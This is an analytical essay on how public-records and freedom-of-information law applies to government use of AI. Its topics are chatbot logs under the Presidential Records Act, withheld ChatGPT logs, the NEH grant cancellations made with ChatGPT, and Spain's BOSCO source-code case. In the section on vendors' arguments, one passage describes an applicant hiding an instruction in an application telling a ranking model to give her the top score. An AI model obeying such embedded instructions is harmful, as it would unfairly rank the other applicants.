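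On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Act was unconstitutional and that President Trump need not comply with it. The White House counsel, David Warrington, followed with a memo the next day, according to a protest letter from Schiff (2026) and other Senate Democrats. *Judge halts White House’s rollback of presidential records-retention policies* (Polantz and Sneed, 2026) reports that Warrington's guidance dealt only with emails and text messages, whereas the Act covers all electronic records. The guidance did not mention the president's or vice president's own records. On its face, it also did not protect chatbot logs, which are neither emails nor text messages. In response to the senators, a White House spokesperson said that "important records will be preserved," according to Good Morning America.

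Historians and watchdog groups sued, and on 20 May Judge John Bates of the federal trial court in Washington granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. He held that the Act is likely constitutional, partly because Congress may designate future presidential records as federal property and regulate them as such. Law&Crime quotes his finding of a substantial risk that the government was no longer fully complying with the Act for electronic records made on personal devices, records that the president or vice president personally creates, and records that the president discards.

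The order binds the White House Office, the National Security Council, the chief of staff and many others, including DOGE, which must therefore preserve presidential records even though the courts have not settled whether FOIA covers it. The order requires all of them to follow the Act, so it should protect their chatbot logs as well as the Signal messages mentioned in CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). But it does not bind Trump or Vice President Vance, according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*. If the president himself types questions into a chatbot, the order does not directly require him to keep the record, even though it is the kind Bates thought was at risk.

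The government appealed to the D.C. Circuit. In September it argued that the Act intrudes on executive power by requiring the White House to preserve such a wide range of documents, according to Foretek's *DOJ Says Records Act Chills 'Candid' White House Advice* (2026). It also argues that advisers will be less frank if their words are kept on file. This argument is serious for human advisers but weak for chatbots, which have no careers to protect, although the president might still ask them more guarded questions. On the other side, John Bellinger, a legal adviser to the National Security Council under George W. Bush, told NPR that a document is often the only record of what a president and a foreign leader said, and that later presidents need it. Michael Edney, who also worked for Bush, thinks Congress could probably require preservation, but he sees constitutional problems in the Act's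 provisions on congressional access and public disclosure.

At the hearing on 16 October the judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where the president's authority over his papers ends, according to Foretek's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (2026). No ruling had been reported as of early November.

Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, then applied the Act to chatbots in a letter to Trump dated 28 October. Time had reported that at an Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025, Trump spent hours asking Grok, Musk's chatbot, about his presidency and legacy, as Cortellessa recounts in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (2026). He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of President Nicolás Maduro, and Grok replied that many would likely celebrate. US forces captured Maduro a few weeks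 later. No evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?*

Raskin and Garcia claim in their letter (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026) that prompts the president and his staff submit in carrying out official duties, and the resulting outputs, belong to the United States and that the White House must preserve them. The text of the Act supports this claim. It covers documentary materials that the president or his staff create or receive in the course of activities that relate to or affect his official duties, and it doesn't require that anyone circulate the material or rely on it. The claim is therefore stronger than a similar one about a federal agency's chats would be under the Archives' memo. The question about Venezuela easily fits the Act's definition, though the ones about Trump's legacy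 perhaps fit less well. In practice, if the conversation took place in Musk's account, the government may own a record that only Musk and his company hold.

The representatives also asked whether the White House keeps records of chats on commercial platforms, whether it has ever failed to preserve any, and whether vendors can retain the chats or train models on them. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* lists these questions and the 11 November deadline for a briefing. One case they cite is an intelligence report that nearly led the US military to intercept a Chinese ship. Officials then discovered that its author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Under the Archives' test, that chat should have been a record from the moment the author relied on it, but until the discovery the author may have been the only person who knew about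 it.

A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law. This commits the White House to little, because the administration considers the relevant law invalid. After Democrats won the House in November, Will Scharf, now the White House counsel, dismissed Democratic lawmakers' requests for information for the rest of the year, saying they were still in the minority, according to WFTV's *House Democrat targets Trump family and top officials in early steps*. He was responding to Democrats' letters in general, and it is unclear whether he had the one on chatbots in mind. Garcia expects to lead the House Oversight Committee from January and could then subpoena the Grok conversation if a record of it still exists.

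## The exemption for internal deliberation

An agency that has kept a chat log as a record may still refuse to release it. Officials in Pennsylvania and Kentucky have withheld ChatGPT logs under the deliberation exemption, which covers drafts and advice. The exemption is meant to stop the public from mistaking a rejected draft for the agency's policy. It is also meant to protect candor, because a junior lawyer may not tell her boss that his plan is illegal if she expects to read her words in a newspaper. Brummett (2026), in the Kentucky Law Journal post *"Preliminary" by Policy?*, adds that officials might keep contrary opinions to themselves if every thought became public.

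In FOIA the exemption comes from a clause on "inter-agency or intra-agency memorandums or letters." To be exempt, a record must be predecisional (made before the decision it relates to) and deliberative (part of the discussion by which officials reached that decision). Facts are generally not deliberative, so an agency that withholds an adviser's opinion must usually release the figures she relied on, unless those would reveal the opinion. The exemption does not cover records more than 25 years old.

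A chat about whether to refuse a permit could meet both parts of the test. A prompt that an official typed after the refusal, to make the letter sound kinder, came too late to be part of the deliberation over the permit. The Kingsland city manager's prompt was similar, since the city had already passed its ordinance. (Georgia's law governs that prompt, and under the federal test a lawyer could still argue that the city was deliberating over how to explain itself.)

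Advice can lose its protection if the agency adopts it. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), a federal agency can no longer withhold a memo as advice if it expressly adopts the memo, or incorporates it by reference, when explaining a final decision. Releasing the memo then wouldn't mislead the public about the agency's policy, because the memo states that policy. The Court also thought few advisers would hold back for fear that their advice would become public if adopted. But the agency has to adopt the memo's reasoning, and following its recommendation isn't enough.

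If an official's letter refuses a permit "for the reasons in the attached assessment," and a language model wrote that assessment, the assessment is public. If the official accepts the model's conclusion but gives her own reasons in the letter, the agency may be able to keep the assessment secret. Whether the adoption rule applies therefore depends heavily on how the agency words its decisions.

### The Pennsylvania and Kentucky rulings

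Governor Josh Shapiro's office refused a request from the public broadcaster WITF for ChatGPT logs from Pennsylvania's state agencies, arguing that the chats were notes and working papers that employees used solely for themselves, and that they were internal, predecisional deliberations. The Office of Open Records largely agreed in February 2026, according to a WITF story run by WPSU (2026), another public broadcaster.

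An agency can try to withhold an employee's chat as notes if she alone uses it. Once she shares it with a colleague, that ground is hard to claim. The agency can then try to withhold the chat as deliberation, a ground that may still apply because it covers discussion among colleagues.

WITF did obtain one log from a pilot program in which 175 employees of 14 agencies used ChatGPT. An employee had asked it to summarize a think tank's article on zoning reform and then asked whether such reforms had succeeded in other states. As WVIA reports, ChatGPT's answers resemble parts of Shapiro's Housing Action Plan, although housing advocates commonly propose the same things. The administration replied that the summary "did not meaningfully influence decision-making" and that the plan therefore needed no AI label. That may be true, but an outsider can't check it from one log. The reply is also awkward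 because the administration withheld other chats as deliberations. The two positions don't contradict each other, since they concern different chats, but an agency should not be able to withhold a chat as deliberation and also claim that the same chat had no meaningful influence on its decision.

Agencies sometimes misjudge what counts as deliberation. In a separate dispute over emails from Shapiro's office, a Pennsylvania judge reviewed many of the messages and ruled that the office had improperly invoked the deliberation privilege for some of them, according to Broad + Liberty.

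In September 2025 Josh Wood asked the city government of Louisville, Kentucky, for all ChatGPT sessions that mayor's office staff had run since January on city devices or for work. The city refused, and he appealed to the state's attorney general, who reviews such refusals. The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025), issued on 19 November, upheld the refusal for the entire chat history but gave different reasons for prompts and outputs.

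It likened prompts to the notes an official might scribble on a yellow pad before starting a draft. It quoted an older opinion saying that officials may keep or destroy such notes as they please, so on this view the city could have deleted the prompts before Wood asked for them. Outputs were exempt because the city's policy requires a human to review everything that AI generates, which made every output a preliminary draft rather than the city's final document.

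The first of Wood's two objections was that a prompt is a message to an outside entity, and so not part of the frank internal discussion that the exemption protects. The Kentucky Attorney General answered that the chats record the use of a software tool and contain no communication with people outside the city. This is reasonable, since typing into a word processor isn't correspondence either. But it undermines the case for withholding outputs, because if ChatGPT is only a tool, it isn't taking part in a frank discussion and its text isn't anyone's candid advice.

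Wood also argued that the chats lost their protection once the city adopted them in a final action. Kentucky's courts have said this about investigative materials, but the attorney general refused to extend it to drafts and notes. Writing a second draft does not "adopt" the first, and any text that is kept appears in the final document, which is public. This reasoning works well when an official rewrites the text. If she copies ChatGPT's output unchanged, the two are the same, and withholding the draft conceals only that ChatGPT wrote it.

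### Policies that require human review

In a footnote, the Kentucky ruling leaves open the possibility that a ChatGPT output is sometimes a record of final action, and explains that its conclusion is based on Louisville's review policy. Two cities could therefore use ChatGPT in the same way, and the one with the better-worded policy would have the stronger case for secrecy. Pennsylvania's policy also permits generative AI only for drafts that an employee then reviews. WVIA notes that if everyone follows it, most of the state government's AI use could be exempt.

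Brummett thinks the Kentucky ruling is legally sound. Based on it, he advises agencies that want to release only finished products to require human review, forbid staff to copy and paste AI responses, define AI use as help with drafting, and train employees accordingly. He concedes that a policy alone would probably not decide a case and reminds agencies that they must not subvert the purpose of the law.

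A review policy is weak evidence that anyone reviewed a particular output, though it is still a good idea because chatbots make mistakes. The Kentucky ruling relies on the city's account of how its staff used ChatGPT. It does not describe any chat or cite any evidence that reviews took place. Staff do not always follow AI policies, as the unlabeled letters in Washington State show. In Pennsylvania, the director of Common Cause Pennsylvania told WITF that it was unclear whether the Shapiro administration was following its own disclosure rules.

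The best way to find out whether staff review the outputs would be to compare them with the documents that the agency sent, as reporters did with the letter from Bellingham's mayor. Under a policy-based exemption, the agency may withhold the logs on the grounds that staff review the outputs, so outsiders cannot check this claim by making the comparison.

A records office could avoid this problem by asking for evidence of review, such as tracked changes, or by reading a sample of the chats in private. Under FOIA, an agency would also have to explain what harm it expects from disclosure, which the Kentucky ruling does not discuss. A general statement that staff use AI for brainstorming should not be enough.

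### The humanities grants

A lawsuit over canceled grants gives the most detailed public example of AI use that an agency could have called drafting. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. In early 2025 its staff rated its recent grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee with no experience in grant administration, then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had not flagged.

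According to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs, Fox submitted the descriptions of 1,162 grants to ChatGPT. For each he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The response had to begin with yes or no and explain the answer in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The answer was yes for an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome and for a museum of metalwork.

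Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose which grants to cancel. In April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. In May 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. By her count, the government ended 1,057 of the grants solely because the review had connected them with DEI.

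These details came out through litigation, not through an access request. ACLS, two other scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued in May 2025. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none of them mentioned keyword searches or AI. Judge McMahon ordered it to complete the record and allowed discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence and answer questions under oath. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT. McMahon concluded that it had not originally searched in good faith. ACLS put the exhibits online in March 2026. Later that month, according to Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), the judge let the scholarly groups repost videos of the testimony because it concerned public officials acting in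 their official roles.

An access request might well have failed. The government maintains that FOIA does not cover DOGE. NEH, which FOIA does cover, had the final spreadsheets, but its acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations in them. A search of NEH's files might have missed the prompt, and NEH could have withheld the spreadsheets as predecisional advice. In a lawsuit about the decision itself, a judge can override the deliberation privilege if the need for the evidence is great enough, but under FOIA the requester's need for a record does not count.

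The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, because Fox had used it only to bring out context. McMahon held that the classifications were the government's own, because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and then adopted the answers wholesale. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step," but the government could not name one grant that he had let continue after reading ChatGPT's explanation and disagreeing with it. McDonald objected to some of the explanations by email, but Fox and a colleague overruled him.

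A description similar to "intermediary step" persuaded Kentucky's attorney general. McMahon rejected the "intermediary step" description because she had evidence of what officials did with the outputs, whereas the attorney general had a policy about what they were supposed to do.

It is less clear that the ruling would help a FOIA requester. McMahon was deciding who was responsible for the classifications under the Constitution, not whether a FOIA exemption covers them. The termination letters never mentioned ChatGPT's explanations. They told grantees that their grants no longer served NEH's needs and priorities, and that NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. The letters' vagueness could have protected the explanations under the *Sears* rule, because the government had not expressly adopted them.

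Express adoption is a sensible requirement for human advice, since a court would otherwise have to guess which of several memos persuaded the official. A court has much less to guess about when an AI's "yes" in a spreadsheet column puts a grant on the cancellation list. It would be better to treat an AI output as adopted if the agency acted on it without any independent judgment, regardless of what its decision letter says.

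McMahon's ruling came from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). After the ruling, ACLS was still pursuing its own appeal on a separate issue, the closure of NEH offices and programs, according to its *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*. The Authors Guild's half of the litigation was still open in August 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

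### Whether a machine's advice needs protection for candor

The argument for exempting prompts from disclosure is that officials use chatbots to think aloud. Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT what "antimatter" meant, and a minister who expects headlines about such questions may stop asking them. An agency could plausibly argue that its staff would explore fewer options if every half-formed question became public.

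The NEH case complicates this argument. Ascher (2026) observes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that DOGE's blunt exchange with ChatGPT made the discriminatory motive clear, and that such direct evidence is extremely rare in constitutional litigation. If Fox had expected his prompt to be published, he might have worded it more carefully, and the plaintiffs would have had a harder case. So one could argue for exempting prompts from ordinary requests while letting courts see them. But this only helps people who can afford to sue. The NEH grantees had the support of national associations, which an applicant for a home-repair grant probably lacks.

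Distinguishing between kinds of prompt makes more sense. Kyle was exploring, whereas Fox ran the same question on more than a thousand projects, so his prompt functioned as a rule for sorting them. Federal courts call the rules that an agency actually applies its "working law," and do not let agencies withhold them as deliberation. Standard prompts for deciding cases seem to belong in that category, as do an agency's standing instructions for its AI system.

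For outputs, the argument from candor is much weaker. ChatGPT will not give more timid advice next week because a newspaper printed this week's. An agency could, however, instruct it to. Fox's prompt also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description," and an official who expected disclosure could just as easily tell it to mention only lawful reasons. That is a good argument for releasing the instructions together with the output. (Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones is a separate problem.)

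The exemption's other purpose, preventing confusion, does apply to outputs, since people might mistake a chatbot's error for official policy. But the agency can prevent most of that confusion by labeling the text as an unreviewed AI draft.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that releasing an output also reveals the prompt, which defeats any protection the prompt deserves. Anyone who reads hundreds of lines that begin with "Yes" or "No" and end with a remark about DEI can work out what Fox asked. This is a problem for exploratory chats, where an answer often restates the question, and the agency would have to redact those passages or sometimes withhold the whole answer. The objection is weak in the NEH case, because a prompt that serves as a rule should be public anyway.

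The table applies these views to the four degrees of AI involvement.

| AI involvement | Prompts and outputs both exempt if policy requires review | Only prompts exempt | Prompts exempt, and outputs where they reveal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting aid | Only the finished letter is public | AI drafts are public, but the official's requests are not | Many drafts stay secret, because they follow her requests closely |
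| Recommendation | The score and justification stay secret as drafts | The score and justification are public | The score is public, but the agency may redact parts of the justification |
| Automatic decision | The output is public, because it is the decision | The output is public | The output is public, apart from passages that restate protected instructions |
| AI agent | If an official must approve the result, the agency can call everything before her approval a draft | The result, database queries and findings are public | The same material is public, apart from passages that repeat the official's instructions |

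The first view, which is roughly Kentucky's, gives agencies an incentive to add a token human reviewer. An agency that openly automates its decisions has no drafts to withhold. If it adds an official who approves every output without reading it, the outputs become exempt even though the decisions are just as automatic. For recommendations and agents, the second view is better as long as it also makes standard prompts public. For drafting aids, the third view seems fair because the official's own thinking is most at stake and the finished letter is public anyway.

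Nobody at the housing agency reconsidered the applicant who came 212th, so the agent's ranking was the decision in her case. Under the first view, she might receive only the final list, from which she would learn nothing new. Under the second, she would also get her score, its justification and the database queries. The queries would not be deliberative under the federal test either, because the address the agent looked up is a fact, not an opinion. The agency would still have to remove other applicants' private details.

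The agent's reasoning text is the part that most resembles deliberation, and it may weigh one household against another just as a caseworker's memo would. But caseworkers didn't write it, so releasing it won't make them write less frankly, though an agency could argue that it deserves the same protection as a memo. The exemption should continue to cover the official's emails to colleagues about whether to trust the ranking.

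## Source code, models and trade secrets

An agency can release every prompt and output and still withhold the software that connects them, usually by arguing that the software is someone's property or that disclosure would help attackers. The owner is often a vendor, but in the clearest case so far, the state owns the software, a Spanish program for electricity discounts called BOSCO. The dispute over its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, took seven years to reach a final judgment.

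### What BOSCO decides

Spain's energy ministry put BOSCO into service in November 2017. A household applies for the discount through its electricity company, which enters details of the applicant and the people she lives with. BOSCO checks them against the legal requirements and returns a green or red flag. The company has to follow the flag but does not see all the personal data behind it. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), the Spanish supreme court judgment that settled the dispute, a red flag comes without reasons unless the program could not complete the check. A rejected applicant can complain to the consumer authorities, but she has to guess why she was rejected.

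In November 2024, Spain's data protection agency classified BOSCO's results as automated individual decisions under EU data protection law, disagreeing with the government, which had called BOSCO a mere tool. El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* points out that a private company takes the last step, applying the discount to the bill. A rejected household therefore has to rely on consumer law and cannot challenge the result in an administrative court.

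Civio, a non-profit that monitors Spanish public institutions, found that the program was rejecting people who qualified. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries received the discount. Civio blamed the complicated application process and unexplained rejections as well as the software, so we cannot tell from these figures how many people BOSCO itself wrongly turned away.

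In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, its test results, its source code, and anything else that would explain how it worked. The ministry did not answer. In February 2019 Spain's Transparency Council, which hears complaints about such refusals, granted access to everything except the code, which it considered protected intellectual property.

Civio could therefore describe two errors without having seen any code. It told the courts that BOSCO wrongly refused some widows and demanded a form of consent from large families that the regulations did not require. This somewhat weakens the claim that nobody can check such a program without its source code, but there may be other errors that Civio did not find.

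### Why two courts kept the code secret

A lower court ruled against Civio in December 2021, and the National Court dismissed its appeal in April 2024. Both courts accepted that the state can own the rights to its software like anyone else, and the National Court thought this was enough to decide the case. Both also accepted that disclosure would be dangerous.

The evidence of danger came mainly from the official in charge of information technology at the industry ministry, whose unit ran BOSCO. The official warned that an attacker who studied the code might find a flaw unknown to the ministry and the makers of its security software. The ministry would struggle to notice the attack and would have no patch to stop it. The attacker could read or change data on applicants' incomes, disabilities and experience of gender violence, and perhaps get into other government databases. Civio's *The Spanish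 National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) also mentions the warning that an attacker could use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that revealing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any application more severe.

The judges accepted this for understandable reasons. Attackers do look for flaws in code, even if the cryptocurrency example sounds silly, and BOSCO handles sensitive data. The National Court noted that Civio could have offered its own technical evidence and had not refuted the government's.

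The National Court also saw little need for disclosure, because anyone denied the discount could still contest that decision. This was the weaker part of its reasoning, since people who receive an unexplained red flag often won't know they have grounds to complain, and a programming error affects everyone in the same position.

### How the supreme court weighed the risks

The Tribunal Supremo could consider whether the risk created by disclosure justified a refusal, but it could not reopen the finding that some risk existed, because this kind of appeal excludes questions of fact. Under Spain's access law, any limit on access must be proportionate, and authorities must consider whether a stronger interest favors disclosure, a step the National Court had skipped.

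Civio argued that BOSCO's code should have no copyright protection because Spanish law excludes legislation and official acts from copyright. The Tribunal Supremo rejected this because BOSCO applies legal rules but is not itself a legal rule, and Civio conceded at the hearing that copyright applied. But the court found that the mere risk of unauthorized reuse could not outweigh the public interest in checking whether BOSCO follows the law. Copyright exists largely so that creators can recover their investment, and the state wrote BOSCO to carry out electricity regulations, not to compete in a market.

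The National Cryptologic Centre's warning that disclosure makes any application less safe weakened the government's security argument, because the same reasoning would block access to all public source code, and the legislature had not created an exemption that broad. The judges also noted that the code contains no applicants' data, and that Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, despite similar risks. They added that an attack on BOSCO would presumably do limited damage, since the government itself had described it as a minor auxiliary tool.

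The Tribunal Supremo also reasoned that openness can improve security, since independent experts may find flaws that the developers missed. This is generally right, but it does not fit well with another part of the judgment.

To limit the risk of copying, the judges suggested that the ministry could forbid Civio to share the code. Only one small organization would then be looking for flaws, and a leak would still help attackers. The judges argued more convincingly that a ministry can foresee most of these risks and design the program to withstand them, and this ministry had known since 2018 that someone wanted the code.

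The court ordered the release of the complete source code to Civio, so Civio did not need its fallback request for only the part that makes the decision. In its reasoning, the court gave examples of possible precautions (a ban on redistribution, a signed promise of limited use, or a duty of confidentiality), but it did not impose any in the order.

Civio goes a bit far in writing that the ruling now applies to any algorithm that public administrations use and that affects citizens. Authorities have to weigh the interests in every such case, and the case for disclosure was unusually strong for BOSCO because it determined a social benefit automatically and without giving reasons, the state owned it, and no independent authority supervised such programs. A government could argue for a different result where a vendor owns the code, or once a regulator has started to inspect it.

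### Whether Civio has the code

Civio was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, and made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. Its page on the case, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, lists the ministry's functional analysis and many court papers, but not the code. The Digital Freedom Fund, which finances litigation on digital rights, has since given the group 25,000 euros to test the precedent elsewhere. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that Civio is preparing requests about algorithms in social security and public employment services, and will record the arguments agencies use to resist.

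None of these accounts mentions the code being handed over or any findings from it, so it is unclear whether BOSCO contains errors beyond those Civio had already reported. The delay fits a pattern of noncompliance with transparency rulings in Spain. Civio counted 324 that the central government had not obeyed between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level.

### The American exemption for business information

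If a US federal agency had written BOSCO, it could not have used FOIA's exemption for business information. That exemption covers trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a "person", a term that includes companies but not federal agencies. An agency that buys its software can use the exemption, and in 2019 the US Supreme Court made this much easier.

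For 45 years, most courts followed a test from *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*, a 1974 D.C. Circuit decision. Information that a company had to give the government was confidential if disclosure would probably make such information harder for the government to obtain in future, or would cause the company substantial competitive harm. A claim of competitive harm required evidence, which a judge could find unconvincing.

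*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* began when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each store received from food stamps. After a trial, the lower court found that disclosure might increase competition among grocers but would not cause them substantial harm, and ordered the release. The department accepted the decision, but a grocery trade association appealed and won in the Supreme Court. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the word "confidential" in the statute does not require competitive harm. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

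The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Breyer, who dissented in part, would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

The difference is large for AI vendors because most companies keep nearly everything about a product private except its advertising. If the housing agency were federal, the vendor of its ranking system might have had trouble under the old test explaining how a rival could profit from knowing that the system misread one application in twenty. Now the vendor can point out that it never publishes error rates and that the agency promised to keep them private.

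FOIA's foreseeable-harm test may restore part of the harm requirement that *Argus Leader* removed. The test did not apply in that case because the request predated it. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that the test applies to this exemption, and that the relevant harm is to the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. The agency had met the test in that case, which concerned a drug maker's clinical trials, but agencies must still connect the particular information to a particular harm.

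The test does not apply where another law forbids disclosure, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to release much of the same business information without authorization. Government lawyers can argue that the test therefore has little effect. It is also unclear what counts as harm. A vendor suffers a commercial loss if it loses sales because the public learns that its product works badly. Under the old test, however, the D.C. Circuit counted only the harm that competitors could do by using the information themselves, and not the embarrassment of customers learning about defects. It would make sense to keep that distinction, since otherwise a vendor would have a stronger claim to secrecy if its product were worse.

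### What earlier requests produced

Researchers began testing access laws on government algorithms well before chatbots became common. Katherine Fink's *Opening the government's black boxes* (2017) found that US federal agencies and courts had treated requests for algorithms inconsistently.

Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 requests to state and local bodies in 23 states for *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). They asked about six predictive programs, in fields such as bail, child protection and policing. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Trade secrecy was one obstacle, but many governments had also never created or obtained documents that explained their systems, so even willing ones had little to release. Some courts cited confidentiality terms in agreements with the charitable foundation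 behind a bail tool, which suggests that owners demand secrecy even without a profit motive.

*Screened & Scored in the District of Columbia* (2022), a later investigation by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, found automated systems across some 20 city agencies, but the center often could not get full details of how they worked.

These studies mostly concern scoring formulas and older software, so their success rates are a poor guide to what will happen with language models. But missing documents are probably a bigger problem now, because an agency can subscribe to a model over the internet and receive only a password and terms of service.

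### Explanations under European data protection law

EU data protection law offers another route, but only to the person affected by an automated decision, who can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved." In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained how this right applies when a company claims a trade secret.

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances inadequate. The customer wanted to know why. The Court held that the company must explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The company might instead explain how different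 personal data would have changed the result.

If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority. That body weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. National law cannot require that trade secrets always prevail.

This approach is better than the one in *Argus Leader* in one respect, because somebody other than the company or its client examines the secret and considers what the individual needs. It would suit the housing applicant who came 212th. An access law would not make the agency work out how she would have ranked with two children, but if the agency were European and its ranking counted as an automated decision, she could ask for roughly that kind of explanation.

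But the right does little for a newspaper or a group like Civio that wants to check the whole system. An applicant could receive an accurate explanation of her own score and never learn that the same error affected forty other people. The authority that examines the secret may also lack staff who understand it.

### The vendors' case

Vendors have three main arguments for secrecy, and they apply to some parts of a system much better than to others.

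One argument for secrecy is that disclosure would destroy vendors' return on their investment. Building a good model is expensive, and a company that cannot keep it exclusive may not build it, or may refuse to sell to governments. The Tribunal Supremo accepted this rationale for protecting software and thought it weak in BOSCO's case only because the state was the author. The argument is strong for a vendor's own code and models, but much weaker for documents about how a system performed in one agency, because the vendor does not sell those documents.

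Vendors fear that rivals will use FOIA requests to copy their products. A rival can file a request as easily as a journalist can, and the agency cannot require the requester to keep the record confidential, because a record released to one person under FOIA is open to all. The risk depends on what the record contains. A rival could use source code immediately, but knowing that a housing agency gives extra points to families with children would not help it build a competing product.

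The third argument is that people will game a system they understand. This is a real concern in fraud detection, where a cheat who knows that the agency only checks claims above $5,000 will claim $4,900. The argument makes little sense for BOSCO, because the conditions for the discount are already public law and a household that meets them is entitled to the money. The housing agency is somewhere in between. An applicant who knew which words scored well could exaggerate how urgently her roof needs repair, but she could not easily alter the city's inspection history. The agency should withhold only the few details about the ranking that help people lie.

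Language models give applicants a new way to game a ranking system. An applicant might hide a sentence in her application that tells the model to give her the top score, and she could write a more effective one if she knew the system's instructions. But people can try this without seeing the instructions, and a system whose rankings fail if its instructions leak is a poor choice for an agency.

Secrecy can also harm vendors, though they tend not to mention this. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge considered a school district that rated teachers with a company's secret formula and could fire them for low ratings. He allowed the teachers to proceed with their claim that they had no fair way to check their scores. He thought the vendor could keep its trade secrets, but that if the secrecy made it impossible to fire teachers fairly,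 the remedy was to stop the district from using the scores to fire them. Vendors might therefore prefer some disclosure to losing the customer.

### Partial release, confidential inspection and contracts

An agency that cannot release all of its source code can sometimes release part of it. In Spain, the ministry might have offered Civio the lines of code that decide who is a vulnerable consumer and withheld those that connect BOSCO to other databases. This would have removed much of the security risk, but it would also have hidden one likely source of error, because a program can apply the right rule to the wrong data. This happened at the housing agency, where the ranking rules were fine but the agent looked up the wrong building.

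Confidential inspection allows a more complete check, but the public has to trust the inspector. The inspector might be a judge, as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, or the requester, as the Tribunal Supremo suggested for Civio. Regulators have their own inspection powers, and classified systems follow stricter rules. If Civio had promised not to reproduce the code and then found that BOSCO still rejected widows, it could announce the error but might be unable to publish the lines that proved it. A sensible agreement would let the inspector publish the findings, with short extracts from the code where necessary.

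Contract terms are probably the most useful remedy, because an agency has the most influence over a vendor before it signs. They matter even more since *Argus Leader*, because under Justice Department guidance issued after the ruling, agencies should consider whether they assured the company of privacy or indicated that they would disclose the information. An agency that states in its call for bids that it will publish test results therefore makes those results much easier to obtain. Amsterdam's standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems take a related approach, separating the explanations a supplier must provide from the technical detail it need only show to auditors.

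A good contract for the housing agency would require the vendor to:

- deliver the logs and the system instructions to the agency, rather than merely allow it to ask for them
- mark specific passages as trade secrets on delivery and give reasons, so that it can't claim the whole file later
- accept publication of test results and error rates
- let outside auditors run invented applications through the system
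- keep the model version available until the deadline for appeals has passed

Delivery matters because, under *Forsham*, FOIA does not cover records the agency has not collected. But vendors may charge more for these terms, and a small city has little bargaining power over a company that sells a standard subscription to millions of customers. Cities could buy jointly, or use one product for decisions about benefits and another for editing emails.

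### What to ask for when there is no source code to read

BOSCO's source code is worth reading because its programmers had to write down a rule for widows, which anyone who understands the programming language can compare with the law. A language model has no such line of code, because its behavior comes from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell by reading them how the model will treat a widow. Reading the ordinary code that runs the model would reveal almost nothing about any particular decision.

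What BOSCO's code did in one place, a system based on a language model does in several.

| Part of the system | What a requester could do with it | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model on invented cases, if she has the expertise and expensive hardware | Very high, unless the company already publishes them |
| System instructions written by the agency | Compare the agency's policy with the law | Almost none |
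| System instructions written by the vendor | Look for criteria that the agency never approved | Some, because vendors spend time refining them |
| Configuration, such as the model version, settings and connected databases | Reconstruct the setup and find faulty data sources | Low, though connection details could help attackers |
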